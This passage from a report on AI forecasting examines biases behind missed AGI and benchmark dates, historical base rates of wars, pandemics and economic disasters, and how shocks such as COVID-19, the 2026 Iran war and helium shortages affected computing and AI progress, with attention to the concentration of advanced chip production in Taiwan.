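A few events could have changed the result. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war. They also acknowledge that the samples were small, the measures of expertise were crude and the participants had little time to think. The study is a reason not to dismiss all 25-year forecasts, but it provides little evidence about forecasts of AI capabilities, which have changed much faster than borders.

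Tetlock and colleagues also describe an error that could directly affect predicted dates for AGI. Many experiments have found that people underestimate how quickly the chance of an event adds up over repeated periods. If an event has a constant probability *f* in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 10% chance in each five-year period becomes 19% over 10 years and 41% over 25.

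Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years and only a 15% chance within 25. Those figures imply that the chance per five-year period falls from 10% to about 1.4% after the first period. If the forecaster has no reason to expect such a fall, the 25-year figure is too low and the median forecast date is too late.

### Rewards for bold dates

Unlike the students in these experiments, many public forecasters benefit from naming a particular date. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large construction projects may understate the time and cost in order to win political approval. The head of an AI company who needs investors has a similar motive.

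Experts get media coverage more for sounding confident than for predicting any particular date. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that experts who want a lot of coverage shouldn't be diffident. A critic can get coverage by saying that AGI will never arrive, and a company head can get it by saying that AGI will arrive next year. Specialists may also exaggerate whatever makes their own subject important. For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues expected nuclear specialists to overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons.

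Optimistic predictions can come from incentives or sincere belief, and the two are hard to tell apart. Elon Musk's promise of a million robotaxis could have come from either or both. Comparing public statements with internal plans would help distinguish them, because a company loses money if it plans around its own exaggerations. Anthropic's internal revenue plan for 2026, for example, was too cautious, though budgets are often deliberately cautious.

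### Which explanation fits which error

The planning fallacy explains why forecasters' dates were too early for projects that they or their companies were carrying out, such as launching driverless cars, but not why outside forecasters' dates for AI benchmarks were too late. People's tendency to underestimate how steeply a curve will keep rising explains the late benchmark dates, at least where forecasters could see earlier scores and relied on intuition.

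This explanation fits other late dates less well. Many people who underestimated AI companies' revenue expected it to double or triple, so they were already thinking in multiples but chose one that was too small. The researchers who predicted in 2016 that AI would prove publishable theorems in 2066 had no obvious growth curve to underestimate, and probably judged from how hard mathematics seemed. Incentives can't easily explain these late dates either, because tournaments reward accuracy and surveys pay the same whatever date a person gives.

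A predicted AGI date can contain several of these errors. A forecaster might expect the ability too late because they underestimate growth, then allow too little time for companies to deploy it. These errors could partly cancel out, so it would be a mistake to multiply every AGI timeline by the delay found among students.

The planning fallacy probably applies to specialists. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. Working in a team may not help. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, reports that business students became even more optimistic when they estimated as a group.

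The results on exponential growth apply less directly to people who model AI trends. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students not to use formal mathematics and gave them 30 seconds per problem, whereas a trend modeller calculates the doubling time. But specialists still rely on intuition when they answer a long survey or decide how far to trust a recent acceleration. Todd made the error even though he writes about AI timelines for a living.

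This error seems easier to correct than the planning fallacy. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, a short reminder that cases were doubling every three days improved people's estimates of the epidemic's growth. But students who had just recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished still made overly optimistic predictions. If specialists respond similarly, their benchmark forecasts should improve sooner than their forecasts of when companies will deploy the technology.

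## How often wars, pandemics and natural disasters strike

Past records give a rough yearly chance for each kind of event that could interrupt AI development, such as a war or pandemic, though nobody knows when the next one will come. Most of these events are unlikely in any one year, but the chance that a given kind happens at least once before a date like 2042 is much larger.

### From a yearly chance to a chance over decades

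If the chance of a shock is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chances of AGI arriving over several five-year periods combine in the same way.

| Chance per year | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 4% | 18% | 45% |

A 1% annual risk is almost negligible in a forecast for 2028 but not in one for the 2050s. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one shock in thirty years is 45%, rather than the 60% given by multiplying 2% by 30, because some futures contain more than one shock. For the same reason, a "once in a century" event has only a 63% chance of happening at least once in a given century, and a 26% chance of happening at least twice.

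The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that a shock in one year doesn't change the chance of a shock in any other year.

### Wars between states

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and each killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war started every 1.91 years on average. The gaps between these starts look random, as they would if every year had the same chance of a new war. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed this model in the 1940s, and it still fits after almost 60 more years of data.

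Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. The record contains 24 large wars in 181 years, about a quarter of all the wars in it and an average of one every seven and a half years.

War sizes follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war exceeds a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power −0.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30% as common, and wars at least a hundred times as deadly are about 9% as common. With a tail this heavy, the average size does not converge, however many wars are counted, because one more war can multiply it. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years, or about 0.6% a year.

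Large wars began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, but the drop could be due to chance. Clauset simulated many histories with the real starting dates and randomly drawn war sizes, and about 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The peace would have to last until about 2100 to be convincing evidence of a lower risk.

With so few large wars, however, the test could easily miss a moderate decline, and Clauset rules out only a dramatic one. A forecaster could therefore halve the historical rate without contradicting the data. In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly found no decline in how deadly wars become once they start.

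In a chapter of Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied conflicts over the past two thousand years, mainly those with more than 50,000 deaths, and allowed for unreliable casualty figures. They found no fall in the risk of war and no sign that a long gap makes the next extreme war more or less likely.

*Forecasting* (2020), an overview of forecasting research, concludes from such work that a few decades of relative peace are not statistical evidence that wars are becoming rarer. It quotes the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought wars were clearly becoming less frequent because his country had just had almost forty years of peace.

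### A conflict over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan is probably the one most relevant to AI. The island is the world's largest producer of computer chips, and about a fifth of global trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, according to Mediafax's *Ce estimări au agențiile de informații americane despre un posibil atac* (2026), a Romanian news report.

China has not invaded Taiwan's main island in the 77 years since the Communists took power in 1949. A common way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is to add two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without it. This gives a yearly chance of 1 in 79, or 1.3%.

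Forecasters have given higher figures, with some reason, since China's military is much stronger than it was for most of that period. In November 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) was 10% by 2028, or about 5% a year if the deadline is the start of that year. The forecast on a separate question about a full-scale blockade, which had only 90 forecasters, was 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035. The probability therefore depends heavily on which event is being forecast, as it does with AGI.

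American officials have become less worried about Chinese military action in Taiwan in the next year. Much of the concern about 2027 dates from 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson said China wanted to be ready to invade within six years (Yang, 2026, *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*). Analysts say 2027 was a target for military readiness rather than a date for an invasion. There is a similar difference between an AI having an ability and that ability being used.

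According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), officials now consider a Chinese invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed the military's preparations, and China's leaders want to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials think the danger could rise from 2028 if the ruling party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins again. Assuming the same chance of invasion every year therefore describes this risk poorly.

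Surveys of geopolitical experts seem far more alarming. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033*, 70% of respondents agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, though only 12% agreed strongly. The share who agreed fell to 50% in the 2024 survey and rose to 65% a year later, according to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035*. It returned to 70% in the latest survey, which Semafor says covered around 450 experts.

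As with the LEAP panel's scenarios, these shares of respondents aren't probabilities, because an expert who puts the chance at 55% and one who puts it at 95% both count as agreeing. That helps explain why von Sydow (2024), in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, found that many experts expected some use of force within a decade while forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low.

The same caution applies to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), in which 40% of respondents foresee another world war within ten years. Clauset's model gives about a 5% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War over ten years, though a world war could be less deadly.

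### Pandemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many later epidemics. They measured intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The distribution of intensity also has a heavy tail, and epidemics at least ten times as intense are about a fifth as common.

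The number of epidemics per year has varied ninefold, so Marani and colleagues calculated the risk separately for different periods. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918–1920 would occur on average once every 91 years at the rate of that time, and once every 400 years at the rate of 2000–2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which the researchers think possible in the coming decades, the average interval would fall to 127 years.

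By this method, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs about once in 59 years, which gives an 82% chance of experiencing one in a 100-year lifetime. The paper's most prominent figure, a 38% lifetime chance of a similar pandemic, is lower because it assumes eight times as many deaths, as might have occurred without lockdowns and other measures. The journal later published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), which is another reason to treat these figures as rough.

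Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a World Bank chapter, relied on simulation instead. Their model produced 100,000 versions of the next year, allowing for diseases jumping from animals to people, air travel and public health measures. The results for respiratory diseases were:

| Deaths worldwide | Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 25 years |
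|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 48% | 80% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 35% | 66% |
| At least 25 million | 2.6% | 23% | 48% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% |

They conclude that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting each year, which seems low beside their other numbers. They suggest that COVID-19 directly killed 11–12 million people in 2020 and 2021, and the table implies that a pandemic that deadly has an almost 4% chance of starting each year. In their simulations, a 2–3% annual chance corresponds to a pandemic that kills roughly 20–35 million people.

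Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic like COVID-19 occurs once in 59 years, or 1.7% a year, so two very different methods put the annual risk at roughly 2–4%. The true risk could be higher, since Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because they exclude laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and unknown diseases. The estimates also exclude future improvements in vaccines, which could lower the risk, but Madhav and colleagues expect it to rise on balance.

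### Eruptions, solar storms and earthquakes

The largest eruption of recent centuries, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, cooled the climate enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the following year. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani wrote in Nature in 2022 that an eruption of that size has a one in six chance of happening this century, or about 0.2% a year.

Estimates for solar storms differ much more. The Carrington event of 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and a similar storm today could damage power grids and satellites. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley put the chance of another within a decade at about 12%, while in 2019 David Moriña and colleagues put it at 0.46–1.88%. Few extreme storms are on record, so the estimate depends heavily on which curve a researcher uses to extrapolate from ordinary storms.

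Taiwan lies where two tectonic plates meet, so large earthquakes are far more common there. An earthquake of about magnitude 7.6 killed more than 2,400 people in 1999, and one of magnitude 7.4 struck 25 years later, in April 2024. One such earthquake every 25 years would mean a chance of about 4% a year, but one interval between two earthquakes is weak evidence for a rate. An earthquake strong enough and close enough to stop chip production for months must be less likely than an earthquake of this size anywhere in Taiwan.

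### Economic collapse

In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) studied economic disasters, meaning falls of at least 10% in a country's output or consumption per person. They found 152 such falls in output across 36 countries and 95 in consumption across 24. A country had about a 3.5% chance of such a disaster each year. The average fall was 21–22% and lasted three and a half years. In the United States, output per person fell by 29% between 1929 and 1933, according to the NBER's 2008 summary of the research.

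Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues later estimated deeper and longer disasters in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*. In their model, consumption falls by about 30% over six years, and roughly half of the loss is permanent.

The 3.5% rate applies to a single country and is probably too high for the countries that lead in AI. The working-paper version of Barro and Ursúa's study, *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, ranks the Second World War as the worst global crisis, followed by the First World War and the Great Depression. Its main examples since 1945 are the Latin American debt crisis and the Asian financial crisis, neither of which began in the United States or China.

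Extreme collapses also make up a smaller share of economic collapses than extreme wars do of wars. A paper quoted in the blog post *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks* estimates the tail exponent for economic disasters at about 5, compared with Clauset's 1.53 for wars. A higher exponent means the probability of an event falls faster as its size increases, though size here means lost output for economic disasters and battle deaths for wars.

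Adding this economic risk to the risks of war and pandemic would count some disasters twice. Barro, quoted in Marketplace (2009), attributes 13 of 158 depressions to the influenza of 1918–1920, and wars caused many of the others.

### When the formula misleads

If the yearly risk of a shock is rising, a long-range estimate that assumes it is constant will be too low. A constant 2% yearly risk gives about a 45% chance of at least one shock in thirty years, but if the risk rises steadily from 2% to 6% over that period, the chance is about 71%. The tripling of epidemic risk that Marani and colleagues consider possible would have an effect of this size.

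Clustering has the opposite effect, because several shocks may fall in the same period and leave others empty. Ten of the 24 large wars in Clauset's data began between 1914 and 1939. Clauset's simulations produced a cluster that dense about 11% of the time, so chance could explain it. Economic disasters, however, do tend to strike many countries together.

Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of a shock is equally likely to be 0% or 4%. The average is 2%, but the chance of a shock over thirty years is only 35%. If one then strikes, the forecaster learns that the rate is 4% and should raise the estimated chance of another.

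The formula gives the chance of at least one shock but not its size, and a few wars and pandemics cause most of the damage. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, 1.4% of the respiratory epidemics caused 68% of the deaths. A record of a century or two may contain no events this large, so a forecaster who uses the record's average will usually underestimate the expected damage.

### The chance of slowing AI

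The table applies the formula to the yearly rates, assuming that they stay constant.

| Shock | Per year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with at least 26,625 battle deaths | 13% | 76% | 99% |
| War as deadly as the Second World War | 0.6% | 5% | 16% |
| Pandemic with at least 10 million deaths | 4.2% | 35% | 72% |
| Pandemic with at least 100 million deaths | 0.6% | 6% | 17% |
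| Eruption as large as Tambora | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |
| Solar storm like that of 1859 | 0.05–1.3% | 0.5–12% | 1–32% |
| Fall of 10% or more in one country's output | 3.5% | 30% | 66% |

Some large shock is close to certain within thirty years, but it may not delay AI. The yearly chance of a delay is the yearly chance of the shock multiplied by the share of such shocks that would slow AI. If one in ten pandemics with at least 10 million deaths set AI back by a year, the chance of that delay would be 0.42% per year and 4% over ten years, compared with a 35% chance of such a pandemic over ten years. The one-in-ten share is made up for illustration, and a realistic share has to be estimated from how earlier shocks affected research and industry.

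Death tolls are a poor guide to that share. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started a war far above Clauset's threshold, yet AI has advanced faster since then than ever before. A blockade of Taiwan could kill few people and still cut off most of the world's advanced chips. Forecasters therefore need to know where a shock would strike and which supplies it would interrupt, and the historical rates of war and disease are almost no help with either.

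### Early forecasts of COVID-19

Specialists have had trouble judging the size of a shock even after it has begun. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. Each person predicted four of the pandemic's effects by the end of the year and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

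The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the public, including the people who scored highest on a numeracy test. But they substantially underestimated the pandemic. Britain's first wave was near its peak when they answered, and a second followed in the autumn. They therefore had to predict how the government, the public and the virus would behave for another eight months, not just extend a steep curve.

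Expert judgement was still useful between February and May 2020, partly because few computer models had published forecasts. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe 13 surveys of disease modellers from those months. They averaged the experts' probabilities, weighting each person equally, to make predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths that others could later check.

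Computer models didn't clearly beat people at forecasting COVID-19, either. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews two earlier comparisons of short-term forecasts, one for Germany and Poland and one for the United Kingdom. People tended to predict cases better than the models did, but a combination of models predicted deaths better than the combined human forecasts.

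All of these forecasters knew that a pandemic was under way. Someone forecasting AI in 2019 could have allowed for a pandemic only by assigning it a yearly probability. Warning signs can improve on a base rate when a threat is visible, as with Taiwan, but even there the officials' outlook covers only the next year or two and depends on an election that hasn't happened yet.

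## What past shocks did to technical progress

Few of the wars, depressions and disasters of the past century slowed progress in computing for long, and the Second World War probably sped it up. Some interrupted the supply of a single part or material, and others moved research or production to new places. None of them cut off most of the world's advanced chips, as a war over Taiwan could, so the record is a weak guide to the shock that matters most for AI.

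### Computing costs since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated the cost of a fixed amount of calculation from 1850 to 2006, using data on 253 devices, from early calculators to personal computers. The rates below are adjusted for inflation and given as ordinary percentages rather than Nordhaus's logarithmic ones.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
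|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

Nordhaus's best estimate for the start of rapid progress in computing is 1944, though nearby years fit the data about as well. The war probably helped. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, because it needed artillery tables. But engineers were already building calculators from electrical relays by 1939, so electronic computers might have arrived within a few years anyway. The war also set some work back, as when bombs destroyed the Z3, a programmable computer that Konrad Zuse had built in Berlin, in 1943.

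These data can't show whether the First World War or the Depression slowed computing. Nordhaus warns that the figures from before 1945 are crude, and his comparison of periods treats 1900–1939 as one period. The cost was also falling so slowly that even a complete stop would hardly show. His counts of machines are a little more informative. Manufacturers built about 780,000 calculating devices between 1911 and 1920, more than six times as many as in the previous decade. The First World War didn't stop calculators from spreading, though a ten-year total could hide a few years of low production.

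After 1945, the cost of computing fell most slowly in a decade that began soon after the 1973 oil shock and included the 1979 one. Expensive oil is a possible cause, but Nordhaus could not establish why the slowdown happened or exactly when it began, and by another of his methods, it started in the 1960s. Even in the slowest decade, the cost of computing halved about every three years.

The financial crisis of 2008 had no clear effect on the trend either. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that computing costs have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, but found no slowdown before then. That slowdown started too early for COVID-19 to have caused it.

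### Productivity in the Depression

Evidence on the Depression has to come from the wider economy. Field argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. His measure is multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His main figure, quoted in Past Speaks' *Alexander J. Field on the 1930s* (2011), is that the United States produced almost 40% more in 1941 than in 1929, with virtually no more hours of work or private capital. That is a gain of about 2.8% a year.

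During the Depression, some technical progress shifted from manufacturing to transport, public utilities and distribution. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006) reports that manufacturing supplied 83% of productivity growth outside farming in the 1920s. In the Depression, manufacturing productivity grew only half as fast and accounted for 48% of the total.

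Other economic historians dispute the ranking. Marginal Revolution's *What was 19th and early 20th century TFP?* (2016) reprints the summary of a paper by Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, who covered more industries and accounted better for labour quality. They concluded that the 1930s did not have the century's fastest productivity growth. Field repeated his claim in *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026). For AI forecasting, the ranking matters less than whether progress stopped in the 1930s, and neither side's estimates suggest that it did.

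Field's result still doesn't show that a depression would leave AI unharmed. He compares only 1929 with 1941, so progress could have stalled during the worst years, until 1933, and then caught up. His measure also counts the spread of existing technology, not just new inventions. Above all, the economy of the 1930s improved with almost no additional private capital, whereas AI companies depend on an enormous amount of it. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026. If investors stopped paying for data centres, AI would probably be harmed more than railways and shops were in the 1930s.

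### American research in the Second World War

The American war effort shows how a government can speed up the technologies it needs. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied every invention funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran much of the wartime research. The funding helped create clusters of technology companies across the United States and led to more new high-tech firms and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because researchers and companies benefit from being near others in the same field.

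A cluster can grow partly by attracting people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, so this evidence is a better guide to where innovation happened than to how much faster the whole country advanced. Field doubts that the war raised productivity generally. Wilson Quarterly's *The Depression's Bright Side* summarises his argument that the real war effort lasted only three years, and that productivity results in that time were poor in as many sectors as they were excellent.

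Both findings can be right, because the US government gave money and scientists to fields such as radar while other industries lost workers and materials. Governments already treat AI as strategically important, so it would probably be among the favoured fields in a future war. But the United States did its research far from the fighting, and Gross and Sampat warn in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* against generalising from that war to other settings.

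### COVID-19 and the chip shortage

The chip shortage of 2020–2022 happened while manufacturers were selling more chips than ever. Worldwide sales rose about 7% in 2020 and 26% in 2021, to $556 billion. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020, and by the time car buyers returned, chip factories had promised much of their capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Carmakers then built millions fewer vehicles than planned.

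AI developers fared comparatively well in that shortage. Nvidia's sales to data centres grew from $6.7 billion in the year to January 2021 to $10.6 billion in the following year. Training runs also kept growing. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Google's PaLM, described in April 2022, took about eight times as many, which is three doublings in less than two years.

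Laboratory closures in 2020 stopped many experiments in biology and chemistry, but AI researchers could work from home on remote computers. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any earlier program. Work that needed people and vehicles on the road was harder to continue. Waymo suspended its rides in March, though it opened a driverless service to the public in Arizona that October.

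This evidence can't rule out an effect of the pandemic on AI, because nobody can observe the same two years without it. Some research projects must have started late, but people also spent more time and money online, which increased the income of the technology companies that paid for AI. Any net delay was too small to stand out from the trend.

### Earthquakes, floods and neon

Four smaller shocks hit the supply of computer parts directly.

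| Shock | Immediate loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | Power cuts stopped the chip factories in Hsinchu | Most production returned within weeks |
| Thai floods, October 2011 | Western Digital's hard-drive shipments fell by half | Shipments took most of a year, and prices longer |
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | About half of the world's chip-grade neon | Chipmakers used stocks and found other suppliers |
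| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, evacuated some factories | Over 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours |

The floods in Thailand did the most damage, because the country made around 40% of the world's hard drives and water filled the factories. Western Digital shipped about 58 million drives in the quarter before the floods and 29 million in the quarter after, and its average price per drive rose by about half. Even so, the floods had no visible effect on AI. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for gamers, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the current boom in deep learning.

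The two earthquakes suggest that Taiwan's chip factories have become better at withstanding strong shaking, but neither tested them fully. The 2024 earthquake struck near the east coast, while most of the factories are in the west. TSMC put its loss at about NT$3 billion, less than 0.5% of its revenue that quarter.

The war in Ukraine disrupted the supply of neon, which chipmakers use in the lasers that print circuits, but it did not damage their factories. Two Ukrainian companies that purified much of the supply stopped work soon after Russia invaded in 2022. Prices rose several-fold, but no leading chipmaker had to stop production. Neon prices had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which persuaded chipmakers to hold larger stocks.

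### The Iran war of 2026

The largest recent test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated against Gulf states, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed. *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), calls this the largest supply disruption in oil market history. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IEA Sees Gradual Hormuz Recovery Tipping Into Significant 2027 Surplus* (2026), the two sides agreed after about three months to end the war and reopen the strait. In August, gCaptain's *IEA Warns Oil Market Risks Mount as Hormuz Disruptions Drain Inventories* (2026) reported renewed fighting there.

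By the end of October the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas from the Gulf, according to Vos Actualités' *Le choc d'Ormuz redessine la carte de l'énergie* (2026). The oil loss averaged about 11 million barrels a day and peaked at 16.1 million. Governments released 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, but diesel still reached a record of over $200 a barrel in September.

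Oil shipments have partly recovered. UA.News' *Energy Agency Estimates Bypassing Strait of Hormuz at $40 Billion* puts the flow through the strait at 10.5 million barrels a day since the start of October, compared with 13.5 million before the war. The IEA's own pre-war figure is 20 million, so the two counts probably cover different products. Gas will take longer because Iranian strikes on 18 March damaged Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and repairs will take almost three years.

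### Helium and chip production

Ras Laffan also produces helium, which chipmakers use for cooling and cannot easily replace. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, and Taiwan depended on Qatar more than any other major buyer did. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

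Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reports that spot prices for helium more than doubled in the first weeks of the shortage and that the American supplier Airgas told a customer to expect at most half its usual amount. By October spot prices had tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

Supply then shifted to the United States, whose helium exports rose by 70%. By July it had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In November a chemist told Marketplace that she had heard of no company shutting a plant, though one of the three suppliers of Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, was restricting deliveries (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

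TSMC had several suppliers and a safety stock, and said in April that it expected no near-term effect on its operations, according to AFP's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). Its later results fit that forecast. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives revenue of $46.7 billion for July to September, 41% more than a year earlier. TSMC's profit margin fell slightly from the previous quarter, which the company attributed mainly to the cost of starting a new generation of chips.

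Record revenue doesn't rule out some lost production, since higher prices can also raise revenue. But in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026), TSMC's chief executive attributed tight supply to customers wanting more chips than the company could make. Chipmakers can also outbid most other users in a helium shortage, because the gas is a small part of the cost of a valuable chip.

Chipmakers may not get through a longer war as easily. Suppliers are drawing on helium reserves in underground caverns, and the US government sold its own reserve in 2024. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, makes a similar point about energy in Hindustan Times' *IEA warns of lasting Hormuz shock, hails India's clean push* (2026), saying that the world economy has shown considerable resilience but that the effects will deepen the longer the crisis lasts.

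### Attacks on data centres

The war also damaged data centres directly. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a third in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the early disruption as localised and limited, because other data centres can normally take over the work of one that fails.

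That backup failed in Bahrain, where the damage spread to a second group of data centres in April. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that in September AWS stopped trying to restore access to its Bahrain facilities and to one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers in Bahrain had already moved their work to other regions, but some of the data that remained is permanently lost.

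The loss was small for AI as a whole. AWS lost one of its 39 regions and part of another. The effect on future construction could be larger. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but by September 2026 it still hadn't signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The war can't be the only reason, since the first attacks came nine months after the announcement. The government is now considering underground data centres, which would cost more.

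METR estimates that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast as before from October 2025 to October 2026, and the war lasted for most of that period. The war's oil shock, the largest on record, therefore had no visible effect on the leading companies' progress within eight months.

### The concentration of chips in Taiwan

In all these cases, the world could replace what it lost or wait for repairs. Chipmakers bought helium from the United States instead of Qatar, and AWS customers used data centres in other countries. But the most advanced AI chips have no comparable second source. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) says every leading AI chip still goes through TSMC's factories, most of which are in Taiwan.

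New chip factories take years to build, even in peacetime. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. It could send experienced engineers from Taiwan and order machines from suppliers that were working normally. A company replacing TSMC's Taiwanese factories after a war might have neither advantage. The Arizona factories would make up for some of the lost production, and AI companies could keep using the chips they already had, but they could add far fewer new ones.

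The recovery times in the record therefore can't simply be applied to Taiwan. TSMC took ten hours to restart most of its machines after a distant earthquake, and the three-year estimate is for one damaged gas complex. Neither is an estimate for rebuilding most of an industry. A blockade could be shorter and do no physical damage, but it would stop materials from coming in and chips from going out. Taiwan's power stations depend on imported gas, and in April its government had secured enough to last until at least May, according to *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro* (Avcıoğlu, 2026).

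Older cases are an even weaker guide because computing then depended less on any one place. Bombs could destroy Zuse's computer in Berlin without affecting ENIAC in Philadelphia. Specialisation has since made chips much cheaper, but also made Taiwan's factories hard to replace.

### Whether shocks caused the missed forecasts

A shortage of computing did not cause the best-known early predictions to fail. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would become chess champion within ten years, from 1957 to 1967, and the cost of computing halved about every two years in that period. Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any human work by the 1980s did overlap with a decade of slow progress in computing after 1975. But by Nordhaus's estimates, computing became more than a million times cheaper between 1985 and 2006, and machines still couldn't do all human work.

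Funding cuts are a more plausible outside cause. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, the US Congress restricted military research money to projects with a direct military purpose, and some AI laboratories later lost support. But Simon and Newell's deadline had passed before Congress acted. Britain cut its AI funding after a critical report in 1973, but the report was a response to the field's disappointing results, so the cuts were as much a consequence of missed expectations as a cause.

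Ford's forecast for driverless cars comes closest to one that a shock spoiled. In April 2020 the company moved its launch from 2021 to 2022 and gave the pandemic as the reason. The pandemic may explain that year of delay but not the rest, because in October 2022 Ford decided to close Argo AI, the company developing its driverless system, and said that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off. Elon Musk's robotaxis, due in 2020, were late by far more than the pandemic could explain.

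The pandemic also disrupted hospitals shortly before Geoffrey Hinton's first deadline for radiologists, but his later deadline has also passed. Outside AI, the pandemic clearly spoiled forecasts, including social scientists' predictions of American attitudes in 2020.

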